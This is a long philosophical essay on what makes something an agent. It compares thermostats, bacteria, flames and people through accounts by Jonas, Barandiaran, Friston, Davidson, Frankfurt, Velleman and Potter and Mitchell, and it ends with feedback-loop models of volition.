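One could object that a list of capacities does not separate agents from everything else. If each capacity comes in degrees, a motion-sensitive light switch has a little representation and perhaps a little autonomy, which makes it an agent to a very small degree. We could require a minimum score, but any particular number would look arbitrary. Requiring all seven capacities would exclude the larva, which cannot plan.

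Chai and Railton can reply that we don't need a line. We use words such as "healthy" and "tall" well without one, and a profile contains more information than a yes or no. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will cope with an unfamiliar room should look at what it represents and whether it learns. Someone deciding how closely to supervise it will care more about planning and autonomy. It is unclear what either would gain from also knowing whether the machine is "really" an agent.

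This reply works well for comparing systems that have some of the capacities, but less well at the bottom of the scale. The grain of sand that Chai and Railton contrast with the larva has no parts that detect anything or direct energy at anything, so there is nothing to score. This suggests a line between systems that have such parts and systems that don't, but the thermostat is on the same side of it as the larva.

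People who resist calling the thermostat an agent may therefore want to distinguish a system's own goals from goals that somebody else chose, a distinction the seven capacities do not make. A householder can turn the dial to 12 °C and the thermostat will pursue the new target just as steadily, but nobody can set a larva to prefer dry land. Chai and Railton's definition of goal-directedness does not separate these cases, because it requires only the capacity to have or acquire goals, whoever chose them.

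## Where a system's goals come from

Many philosophers hold that a thermostat is not an agent because the goal it pursues is not its own. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent acts for goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if something can go well or badly for that system.
3. Nothing goes well or badly for a thermostat.

If all three are true, a thermostat is not an agent. The third is the easiest to accept. When the heating fails, the householder gets cold and the owner pays for the burst pipes, but the thermostat itself is not harmed. When we say that damp is bad for a thermostat, we mean that it makes the device less useful to us.

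"Own" means more here than in Franklin and Graesser's definition, which only required the drive to operate inside the system. The difference comes from the second premise, which makes having a goal depend on having something to lose. That dependence isn't obvious, so the premise needs a defence.

### Having a purpose and serving one

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) that cyberneticians, in defining purpose, confused serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it. It has a sensor and a rudder connected by feedback, but Jonas thought that in an animal a want comes between perceiving and moving. A fox that smells a rabbit goes after it if hungry, but may not if it has just eaten.

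Jonas traced wants back to metabolism, the chemical turnover through which an organism uses food to rebuild itself. A machine exists whether or not it is running, so we can turn off a thermostat in May and turn it on again in October. An organism that stops taking in matter and energy falls apart, so it has to keep doing something to exist. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes a later essay in which Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

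This contrast is slightly overstated. Bacteria kept frozen for years in laboratories start growing again after they thaw, and some bacteria form spores that last for years with no detectable metabolism, much like a thermostat that sits idle in summer. Jonas's claim is true of organisms at temperatures where their chemistry keeps going, because a cell then decays quickly unless it rebuilds itself, whereas a thermostat decays slowly and never rebuilds anything.

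### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turn ideas like these into a definition. They hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is a source of activity, and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it.
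- Normativity: it regulates this activity by norms that come from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by them.

The argument for the first condition, that an agent must set its own boundary, is a regress. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up one "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every system depended on an observer in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some systems must therefore set their own boundaries, as a cell does by making its membrane. A thermostat doesn't do this, so we have to choose where to draw its boundary. But the regress shows only that some things have boundaries of their own, not that agents must.

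Interactional asymmetry is hard to define. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. We might look instead for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes around it. But someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it are in almost the same physical situation for nearly the whole way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe the system and its environment with two coupled equations,

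dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

where S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Each affects the other, so nothing in the equations marks either as the agent. The asymmetry comes from a further rule, by which the system sometimes changes the conditions under which the two interact. The diver's leg muscles do this at the edge of the cliff, when they replace standing on rock with falling through air. After that, gravity does the rest for diver and faller alike.

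A system can meet some of these conditions without the others. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremor, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of hers. When a cat pulls a kitten close to warm it, the action is the cat's. The result still meets one of the kitten's own norms, because the kitten has to stay warm to live. A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because switching on the heater changes how the house and the weather affect each other. It fails the other two because both its boundary and its target depend on people.

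### A norm in a loop of chemicals

In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) uses a simple model of an early cell to show how a norm could arise without a designer. Three chemicals, A, B and C, take part in a loop of reactions:

A → B + W
B → C + M
C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form a membrane. If we add the three reactions, B and C cancel, leaving A + F → 2A + W + M. Each turn of the loop uses one food molecule and produces an extra A, some waste and a membrane molecule. The membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react, so the loop helps maintain the conditions it needs.

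Each reaction now has a right rate. If B yields M too slowly, the membrane fails and the chemicals drift apart. If the membrane lets in food too quickly, the cell bursts. A reaction cannot break the laws of chemistry, but it can run at the wrong rate for keeping this cell going. That rate would be wrong for the cell even if nobody were watching.

If B makes too little M, the cell stops existing. A sceptic can accept all the chemistry and still deny that anything has gone badly *for* the cell, since a sandcastle also stops existing when it dries out. Barandiaran would answer that the sandcastle, unlike the cell, wasn't doing anything to stay in existence. That difference is real, but it won't matter to someone who thinks things can go badly only for beings with feelings. For them, the second premise excludes the bacterium as well as the thermostat.

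### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When their motors turn counter-clockwise, the cell swims fairly straight. When the motors switch to clockwise, the cell tumbles and then sets off in a more or less random direction. In effect, the cell compares the concentration of food now with that of a few seconds ago, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising.

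Suppose, for simplicity, that the cell can swim only towards the food or away from it, at 20 micrometres a second. Runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds, runs away last 1 second, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.7 seconds and moves the cell 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. The cell therefore approaches the food at about 3.7 micrometres a second on average, although it never picks a direction. If the food is spread evenly, runs last equally long both ways and the cell makes no progress in either direction on average.

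*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) uses the way a swimming bacterium changes direction to distinguish regulation from mere feedback. Receptors on the cell detect chemicals in the water. When conditions get worse, a phosphate group attaches to a protein called CheY, which then binds to the flagellar motors and switches them to clockwise rotation, making the cell turn. Metabolism builds all these parts and supplies their energy, but the receptors and signalling proteins determine when the cell turns, and they play no part in building the cell.

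Bich and colleagues reserve "regulation" for control by a dedicated subsystem of this kind. They call the simpler alternative "dynamic stability", in which the parts that do the basic work also absorb disturbances. In a chain of reactions, for example, a surplus of the product may slow the enzyme that makes it. This is negative feedback, but no part of the cell specialises in it. Such a response tends to get slower and less specific as the network grows, because each change has to spread through many local reactions. A dedicated subsystem can quickly switch the cell from one behaviour to another.

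The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy made a similar distinction but ranked the two sides differently. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, he considered interaction within the whole system the primary form of regulation in organisms, and fixed feedback mechanisms a secondary, machine-like one.

A bacterium can be misled when its swimming does not depend on its metabolism. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, because they fit its receptors. A lamp next to a thermostat causes a similar error, but that error leaves the householder cold, whereas the bacterium itself goes hungry. Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium whose swimming does depend on its metabolism as their clear case of an agent. Such a cell should be harder to mislead, since it responds to how well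 it is doing.

A heating system, like the bacterium, has a dedicated subsystem for regulation. Its thermostat burns no fuel and warms no air, but it determines when the heater does. The heating system lacks the rest of Bich and colleagues' account, in which the regulating and regulated parts belong to something that keeps rebuilding both. The heater doesn't make the thermostat, and neither repairs the other.

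### Flames and hurricanes

If maintaining oneself is enough to have goals, a candle flame has goals. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane also maintains itself. Its winds speed up evaporation from a warm sea, and the vapour gives off heat as it condenses, which drives the winds. If these processes stopped, the flame would go out within moments and the hurricane would die out within days, so by Jonas's reasoning a draught should be bad for the flame.

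To handle such cases, the psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes self-maintaining systems from recursively self-maintaining ones, a distinction that Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) adopt in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. A self-maintaining system contributes to the conditions it needs. A recursively self-maintaining system can also change how it does so when conditions change. The bacterium swims straight when conditions are improving and tumbles when they are worsening. The flame can only burn, even when the wax runs low. A hurricane that drifts over land weakens and dissipates, and it has no mechanism for turning back to sea.

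Barandiaran adds that the simplest self-maintaining patterns are too uniform to have an organisation. His example is Bénard cells, the rolling columns of liquid that form in a shallow pan heated from below. Each molecule of the liquid does much the same as any other, and the pattern disappears once the heat is off. In a living cell, by contrast, the membrane and the enzymes contribute in different ways to keeping the whole going.

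Putting the two ideas together sorts the cases as most people would:

| System | Its activity keeps it in existence | A dedicated part changes what it does as conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | No |
| Thermostat and heater | No | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

But the second premise mentions only things going well or badly, which seems separate from adaptability. A mutant bacterium whose flagella don't work can't swim to food, yet starving is as bad for it as for its neighbours. If so, a system can have something at stake without being able to do much about it, and we need another reason to deny that the flame has anything at stake. The best reason available is that the flame lacks differentiated parts, but differentiation is a matter of degree. A hurricane has an eye, an eyewall and bands of rain that affect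 one another. Barandiaran places some large thunderstorms between simple physical patterns and organised systems such as living things, because they have distinct parts.

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) accepts that self-production is too narrow a basis for purposes. He grounds them instead in an organism's capacity to control its own processes and behaviour to maintain itself. This excludes the flame from the start, but it makes purpose depend on regulation as well as need.

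### Pendulums and people

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that would cover everything in the table. His free energy principle starts from the observation that anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. A living person's temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37 °C. The "surprisal" of an observation s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is how probable the observation is for that kind of system, so lasting means keeping surprisal low. A system can't calculate its surprisal directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy

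F = −ln p(s) + D

where D measures how far the system's internal estimate of its surroundings is from the best estimate given s. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal. The system can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting to make its observations less surprising.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, objects that this describes "pendulums and people alike". If a quantity varies around its average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a deviation of d adds d²/(2σ²) to the surprisal. If a person's temperature averages 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a fever of 39 °C adds 2²/(2 × 0.5²) = 8. If air currents jostle a pendulum so that its angle has a standard deviation of 1 degree, being 4 degrees from the vertical adds 4²/2, which is also 8. Recovering from the fever and swinging back to the middle therefore reduce surprisal by the same amount.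 Nave concludes that Friston's followers must either treat goals as a convenient way of speaking or accept that pendulums have them too.

She compares the bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which adjusts supply to keep the voltage steady. The centre runs on electricity, so it depends on its own success. But if the power fails and the backup generators run out, the wires and chips remain, and the centre can start again when the power returns. In a cell, the parts themselves depend on the activity continuing.

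In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues respond to the charge about pendulums by conceding that coupled pendulums reduce free energy in a minimal sense. They reserve a stronger sense for systems that model the future and can therefore select actions by their expected consequences. Friston and colleagues added in 2023 that only certain systems, which they call "strange" particles, behave as if they were inferring their own actions. These distinctions separate people from pendulums by planning and self-monitoring, but a machine might have both, and it is doubtful that a bacterium plans anything. So they don't meet Nave's demand for a difference between living things and machines, which is a failure only if one thinks such a difference exists.

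Nave's own distinction is not quite secure either. Suppose a thermostat in a polar hut has a circuit that cracks below −30 °C. As long as it is set to 20 °C, its activity keeps it in existence. Nave can reply that it only protects its parts and doesn't rebuild them, but it isn't clear why rebuilding should be decisive. A better reply is that the thermostat's target has no connection with its needs. If someone sets it to −40 °C, it will let the hut cool until the circuit cracks. A bacterium's targets mostly match its needs, largely because of its ancestry.

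Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, raise a different worry about all such accounts. If the organisation of Sid's body fully explains why he climbs a hill, his wanting to reach the top seems to make no difference to what he does. They require behaviour with a goal to differ measurably from behaviour without one, in a way that ordinary physiology doesn't already explain. They suggest that the difference may show up as extra unpredictability in the body, which they admit is speculative. Their requirement seems too strong. Turning a thermostat's dial measurably changes the room's temperature, and an engineer can explain the change completely by the position of a contact. The set point still makes a difference, because it is the position of the contact. Sid's wanting might likewise be part of how his body is organised.

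### Agency that does not start from survival

In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), the philosopher Tyler Burge also grants agency to very simple organisms, but on different grounds. He thinks action evolved before perception or any other kind of representation. A paramecium, a single-celled organism covered in tiny hairs, swims by beating the hairs in coordination. Burge counts this as action, even though the paramecium represents nothing, because the whole organism produces the behaviour and the behaviour serves a function for it. Digestion also has a function, but it is a process inside an animal, not something the whole animal does.

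Burge's "natural norms" are standards for fulfilling an organism's biological functions well. They apply whether or not the organism can understand them, and nobody has to set them. A frog that misses a fly falls short of one. Since reproducing is a biological function too, these norms aren't limited to keeping the individual alive. It is hard to say when behaviour belongs to the whole organism. Shivering involves most of the body and helps keep it warm, but we hesitate to call it something a person does.

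Babcock and McShea count agents as goal-directed systems, but deny that being directed at a goal always makes something more of an agent. They consider even a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it down, but it has hardly any agency because it controls no part of itself. On their view, agency depends on the control that larger structures inside a system exert over smaller ones, so a dung beetle has more agency than a bacterium and less than a person. They credit even a hurricane with some agency, since its rotating mass of air directs the eye and eyewall within it.

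Babcock and McShea accept that, on their view, a bacterium in evenly mixed water has more agency than one swimming up a trail of food, because nothing outside the first bacterium is directing it. Dung beetles use the sky to walk in a straight line, and when researchers fitted them with small caps that blocked their view of it, the beetles wandered aimlessly. Babcock and McShea say that this gives the beetles greater agency. They don't think more agency is always better, because a bacterium that never finds food will starve.

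Babcock and McShea's own example of two swimmers seems to count against this. One swimmer is dragged out to sea by a current and has lost some of her agency. Another swims out to get away from noisy children, and they count her as an agent because her wants control her movement. She uses the noise to judge where not to be, but it doesn't push her. A trail of food is much more like the noise than the current, because the bacterium responds to it using its own receptors and motors.

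### Who chose the bacterium's goals

Natural selection fixed what a bacterium seeks, much as an engineer fixes what a thermostat controls. Cells that swam towards sugar left more descendants than cells that didn't. Desmond (2023), in the draft paper *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, makes a similar comparison with a robot lawnmower. If selection fixed in advance how a bacterium responds to each stimulus, the bacterium no more causes its own behaviour than the lawnmower does. In both cases, the real cause would be whatever designed the system.

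One reply is that natural selection has no goals of its own. The thermostat's goal belongs to the householder, but there is no one else the bacterium's goal could belong to. This doesn't show that the goal is the bacterium's own, because it might belong to no one.

A stronger reply is that a goal can belong to the thing designed even if it originated in someone else's plans. Shepherds deliberately bred collies to herd sheep, but a collie that rounds up children in a park is still doing what it wants to do, and it gets restless if it can't. This reply weakens the objection about natural selection, but it also weakens the popular argument against the thermostat that somebody else chose its target. That argument has to rest instead on the claim that the thermostat has nothing at stake. A later section considers whether AI systems also have nothing at stake.

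The self-maintenance accounts can also explain a system's goals without appealing to its history. If chemists assembled a working cell from scratch, it would have no ancestors, but it would need food as much as any other cell. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, its norms would come from its present organisation. History explains why existing bacteria have receptors that fit their needs, but a cell would have needs without it.

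Desmond proposes that an organism acts for itself where selection has not already settled what it will do. He defines deliberation as weighing several goals and choosing an action that none of them determines, and he applies this even to *E. coli*. The proposal partly fits a dog torn between its dinner and a visitor at the door. It is less convincing for a bacterium in water that contains both food and poison, because selection could also have shaped how the cell combines the two signals.

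### Goals that keep nobody alive

A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal because its barbed sting tears out of its body. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. If an organism's norms all came from maintaining itself, these behaviours would be malfunctions, but they are among the things that bees and salmon do best. Burge's natural norms include reproduction, so they fit the salmon better. The bee is a harder case because worker bees rarely reproduce. Babcock and McShea suggest that for some behaviour the colony may be the agent and the insect mainly a part of it.

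People's goals depart from survival in more ways. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause she may have taken up from friends only a year ago. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms can also belong to psychological and cultural forms of life that sustain themselves. Even if a norm comes from society, the individual makes it her own and acts on it, and whether she succeeds or fails by it affects how she sees herself. On this view, the hunger striker is maintaining herself as a campaigner while harming her body. That may be true of some hunger strikers, but a similar description of a man who jumps into a river to save a stranger's child would be strained. He is trying to keep the child alive, and his idea of himself may play no part in it.

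Read carefully, the second premise is compatible with these cases, because it requires that something can go well or badly for a system with goals of its own, not that each goal be good for the system. The hunger striker and the rescuer both have plenty to lose. But then we can't use the premise to tell which of a person's goals are her own. A clerk who doesn't care about his company's aims still acts when he files its papers, and he may do it for the wages. If someone hypnotised him to file papers, he would have just as much at stake in life, yet the goal would seem less his. Part of the difference may be whether he could drop the goal on reflection, which depends on the higher control loops described in a later section.

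## When a movement is the agent's own doing

When the lights go down in a cinema, a person's pupils widen, and if the room is stuffy, her sweat glands open. Both responses work much like a thermostat, and both are good for her. But widening her pupils isn't something she does, as taking off her coat is. So an organism can have goals of its own even though not everything its body does to serve them is its own doing.

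### Causes of the right kind

According to the standard theory of action, a movement is an action if the agent's reasons caused it in the right way. Davidson defended this view in 1963, in the paper that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He takes a reason to consist of a desire, or some similar attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it. In one of his examples, a man boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to London in England and believes the plane is going there, but it is going to London, Ontario. He didn't intentionally board a plane to Ontario, but it was still something he did, like alerting the burglar by turning on the light. The widening of the woman's pupils isn't intentional under any description, because although she may want to see better, that desire isn't what makes them widen.

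Davidson insisted on causes because someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man wants milk and also wants to avoid a phone call, and he leaves for the shop just before the phone rings. Either desire would make sense of his leaving. If he went only for the milk, the difference between the two desires must be that only the desire for milk caused him to leave.

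On this view, whether a thermostat acts depends on whether McCarthy or Searle was right about its beliefs. If it literally has a belief and a goal, these cause the heater to come on, and the thermostat may well be acting.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself showed that having the right causes is not enough to make a movement intentional. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand opens. They would have been a reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he never chose to and didn't do it intentionally.

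Davidson compares the climber's case with one he credits to Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong had proposed that the events must roughly follow the agent's plan, and the gunman hadn't planned for pigs to kill the victim. Davidson wasn't sure whether this proposal solved Bennett's case, but he thought the problem raised by the climber's case was insurmountable. The climber's case departs from normal action before his hand opens, and everything afterwards goes as a murderer would have planned it. Requiring that the climber first want to loosen his hold wouldn't help, because that want could unnerve him too.

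Davidson despaired of spelling out how beliefs and desires must cause an action, but he kept the causal theory. He thought we have to speak of causes here because we lack exact laws, and he argued elsewhere that no strict laws can connect mental states with physical ones.

Something similar can happen to a thermostat. Suppose the strip closes the contact, and the click jolts a loose wire that starts the heater. Closing the contact caused the heat, but only by luck. An engineer can point to the route the current should have taken, but nobody can point to the equivalent route in the climber. We can also detect the thermostat's fault more simply, without knowing how the heater came on, because the heater keeps running after the room reaches 20 °C and the contact opens.

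### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt built an account of action on a similar idea in a 1978 paper, reprinted as *The problem of action* (1988). He argued that causes of any kind can produce a mere bodily movement instead of an action. In his example, a man at a party means to spill his drink as a signal for his accomplices to start a robbery. The plan makes him so anxious that his hand trembles, and the drink spills. Frankfurt accepted that actions, like other events, probably have causes, but denied that a particular kind of cause is part of what makes something an action.

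He looks instead at what happens during the movement. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, if it would adjust to compensate for forces that interfere with its course. A purposive movement is an action if the agent is the one guiding it.

This gives a plausible verdict on the climber. Suppose the rope catches on his glove as his hand opens. A man letting go on purpose would shake it free, but the unnerved climber wouldn't, and he might well grip harder if he regained control of his hand. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes from such cases that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the intuition that control identifies agency.

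Frankfurt also objects that causal theories misdescribe how we know what we are doing. Someone writing her name seems to know from what is happening now that she is acting, without working out how the movement came about. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, a set of lecture slides, questions whether a causal theorist has to accept this objection. The objection seems rather weak, because her intention to write her name lasts as long as the writing does. If she is aware of that intention, she is aware of something present that is also a cause.

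Guidance doesn't require constant correction. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. If he had fallen asleep, the car might have followed the same path with nobody guiding it.

As Frankfurt notes, guidance closely resembles feedback control. He explains that the mechanisms ready to correct a movement may never have to act, because no "negative feedback" occurs to trigger them. Similarly, on a mild day a room may stay at 20 °C without the thermostat ever turning on the heater. The thermostat still controls the temperature, which it would not do if its battery were flat.

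Some movements are too quick for this kind of control. A pianist can play notes so close together that she can't feel one finger land and correct it before the next note, yet she certainly plays each one. Frankfurt could reply that she guides the passage as a whole and would slow down if it began to go wrong. That reply works for the pianist, but less well for someone who flicks a single crumb off a table.

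Being ready to intervene may not be enough to make a movement the agent's own doing. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is ready to stop the car while the learner drives. Perhaps both guide the car, but only the learner is turning the wheel.

### Pupils, spiders and strings

Pupils widen as the light fades. Frankfurt calls this movement purposive because they would widen further if the light faded further. He denies that it is an action because the guidance comes from a mechanism with which the person cannot be identified.

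Frankfurt compares two spiders to show that action isn't peculiar to people. One walks along the ground. The other's legs move in similar patterns because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first spider makes its own movements. Its digestion is also purposive, but Frankfurt doesn't attribute digestion to the spider as he does walking. He thinks we can see these differences without first deciding whether spiders have reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places the first spider's walking between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

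A defender of Davidson could object that Frankfurt's spider may have intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises this possibility and cites a review of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. The objection is serious because some jumping spiders reach their prey by long detours on which they lose sight of it. But Frankfurt could use a simpler animal, such as an earthworm, and compare its crawling with its being dragged.

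A technician can bypass a thermostat much as the boy bypasses the spider when he moves its legs with strings. If the technician switches the heater by hand at exactly the moments when the thermostat would have, the technician is running the heater, not the thermostat. But an ordinary thermostat has no equivalent of digestion, because it has only one loop, whereas a spider has many and we can ask which of them belong to what the spider is doing. The thermostat passes if guidance is the agent's whenever it comes from inside the system, but by that criterion the pupils' movements pass too. It fails if something more than a local loop has to do the guiding, because it contains nothing more.

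Frankfurt distinguishes the problem of explaining guidance from the problem of explaining when it is attributable to the agent, and he does much more to solve the first. Breathing shows how hard the second is. A swimmer who holds her breath under water is doing something, but when she is asleep, a mechanism in her brainstem controls her breathing. Most of the day she could take over at any moment, but if her breathing became slightly too shallow, the mechanism would correct it before she noticed.

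Even control by a person's own intentions may not be enough to make a movement that person's doing. Christopher Peacocke, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and each time decides to stimulate his nerves so that his body moves as he intended. The movements fit the man's intentions and would change if the intentions did. Peacocke still denied that the man was acting intentionally, because each movement depends on another person's decision. If we replace the neurophysiologist with a chip that does the same thing automatically, the chip is something like a prosthesis, and most people would say that the man moves his own arm.

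### Velleman's missing agent

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), David Velleman raised a deeper objection to the causal story, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. He argued that nobody in this story does anything, and that the person is merely the place where these events occur. He called this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*).

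In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but his replies grow sharper until they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had led him, without his noticing, to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his remarks harsher. His desires caused the decision, and the decision caused his remarks in the ordinary way. But he may reasonably feel that the decision formed in him without his making it.

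Velleman argues that when someone acts in the full sense, the agent's contribution is to consider possible reasons and add his own force to the better one. Frankfurt had given this role to desires about desires, which the next section covers, but Velleman objects that a person can feel as detached from those as from any other desire. He therefore gives the role to a motive that people cannot detach themselves from while still deliberating, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether to act on that desire is looking for reasons, so the desire is already moving her.

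This desire adds its force to whichever motive seems to provide the stronger reason. Velleman thinks that it thereby does what we say the agent does. He doesn't find it strange for a part of the person to do this, since we also say that a person digests her dinner, although strictly speaking her digestive system does it. In the quarrel, the man's grievances shaped his remarks without this desire playing a part.

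Velleman's answer works better for the quarrel than for the climber. Suppose the climber decides that he has most reason to let go, and wants to do what he has most reason to do. That thought might horrify him so much that his hand opens before he acts on it. The motive Velleman describes would then have helped to cause the movement, but the climber still wouldn't have let go intentionally. So an account like Velleman's still needs something like guidance.

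A thermostat has no reasons to weigh, but a slightly more complex controller could score a building's comfort against the cost of electricity and heat the building when comfort scores higher. A comparison would then come between its inputs and its action. But the controller would still heat a building on the morning of its demolition, because it can't assess whether a high comfort score is still a reason to heat. It lacks Velleman's motive. The spider lacks it too, so his account fits what persons do at their best but doesn't explain simpler action.

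In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby rejects the standard story itself. She argues that we should stop looking for the agent among the workings of the mind and recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits. We then don't need to translate "she took off her coat" into a series of events inside the woman. That seems reasonable for people, whom we already recognise as agents, but it helps less with a bacterium or a machine, where we want to know whether it is an agent.

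### The whole organism as a cause

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) defend "agent causation", the idea that an agent as a whole can cause things, without assuming that the agent reflects on its reasons. Many philosophers find this idea mysterious because the real cause always seems to be something else, such as the organism's surroundings, one of its parts, or the particles it is made of. Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria that together are meant to rule out these alternatives. They treat each criterion as a matter of degree and use living things as their examples. The table applies the criteria to an ordinary thermostat.

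| Criterion | What it requires | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings | No; its strip has to take on the temperature of the room |
| Persistence | Lasting through time, which organisms do by constantly renewing themselves | Lasts only passively, as a rock does |
| Endogenous activity | Starting activity from within, with outside information as a guide | No, or very little if it has a timer |
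| Holistic integration | Parts so interdependent that none determines the behaviour alone | No; the strip closes the contact |
| Low-level indeterminacy | The smallest-scale physics doesn't fix the next state | Yes, as for everything else |
| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a pattern, which many microscopic arrangements can produce | Yes |
| Historicity | A history of selection or learning that explains the system's responses | Partly, through its designers |
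| Agent-level normativity | Signals that mean something good or bad for the whole system | No |

Multiple realisability is meant to show that the particles don't do all the causing. Potter and Mitchell give the example of a typical nerve cell, which fires if it receives enough signals within a short period. Changing the signals' timing slightly wouldn't stop the cell from firing, but removing enough of them would. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the overall pattern of signals causes the cell to fire. Likewise, moving a few atoms in the thermostat's strip makes no difference as long as the strip still touches the contact, so the heater came on because the strip was cool enough.

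This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on indeterminacy. It would work just as well if physics fixed every movement of every atom, since the heater would still depend on the strip's position and not on the details of how its atoms move. Potter and Mitchell treat indeterminacy as necessary because they think complete determination at the lowest level would rule out higher-level causes, but the example of the strip suggests that it wouldn't.

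Integration separates the bacterium from the thermostat more convincingly. In ordinary conditions, the state of an *E. coli* cell's metabolism constantly modifies the pathway from receptor to flagellum, and the cell also combines information about acidity, temperature and the concentration of dissolved substances. The same signal can therefore lead to different behaviour when the cell's metabolism is in a different state. Potter and Mitchell argue that the pathway looks like a simple chain of causes, and so might seem to do the swimming itself, because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant.

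They also answer the philosophers who say that beliefs and desires, rather than agents, cause actions. They argue that only an agent can have beliefs or desires, so when an agent's whole set of such states works together to produce an action, that is the agent causing it. Davidson could accept much of this, since he never thought a desire could exist without someone who had it. But he would still want to know why the climber's desire produced an accident.

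Potter and Mitchell's criteria are better at identifying agents than at identifying which of an agent's movements are its actions. The climber is alive and integrated, and his fear means something for him as a whole, but his hand still opens without his doing it. The criteria also don't distinguish a person's actions from the movements of her pupils. Her pupils' width depends on her alertness and mental effort as well as on the light, and the reflex exists because it helped whole animals survive.

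In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) denies that organisms exercise agency in their own development, arguing that the evidence doesn't support the literal claim that they purposively control it. An embryo maintains itself, is highly integrated and has a long evolutionary history, so there must be some other reason why its growth isn't an action.

One way to fill the gap is to combine integration with guidance. A movement would belong to the whole organism to the extent that the organism's other needs, perceptions and goals could redirect it while it was under way. A spider can stop walking when a shadow passes over it, or turn if it detects prey. The woman in the cinema can stop halfway through taking off her coat because it is in her neighbour's way, or use the same arm to wave to a friend. Her goals can't redirect her pupils in the same way, although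 she can make them narrower by looking at something bright. Breathing falls in between, which is the right result. The thermostat's switch depends on one reading and one setting, so nothing else in the device could redirect it. When the climber's hand opens, the other things he wants can no longer redirect it, including his wish not to kill his companion.

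## Volition: how persons regulate their own motives and thinking

Volition is the capacity to decide which of one's motives or thoughts will lead to action. A woman on a diet who notices she is reaching for a biscuit can stop her hand. She can also ask whshe wants to diet at all, or whether she only started because a colleague did, and she exercises volition when she answers that question. A thermostat does not evaluate its target of 20 °C. But some psychologists describe what the woman does entirely in terms of feedback loops, and if their description is complete, a will consists only of many thermostat-like loops connected in the right way.

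### Loops that set the targets of other loops

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William Powers proposed that people act to keep what they perceive at chosen values. A driver, for example, turns the wheel as far as the wind requires to keep the car where she wants to see it in the lane. Powers arranged these control loops in nine levels. The lowest control simple sensations, such as the tension in a muscle, and the highest control principles and "system concepts", such as a person's idea of who she is. Only the lowest loops drive the muscles, and the others work by changing the set points of loops below them. If the driver has promised to meet a train, her principle of keeping promises gives her the goal of reaching the station. That goal determines which road she wants to be on, and so how far she wants the wheel to turn.

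Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed this hierarchy in *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1998). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Self-Regulation* (2026) says that in their model, people monitor the difference between actual and desired states and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Goals about what to be, such as being a considerate friend, come above goals about what to do, such as cooking dinner.

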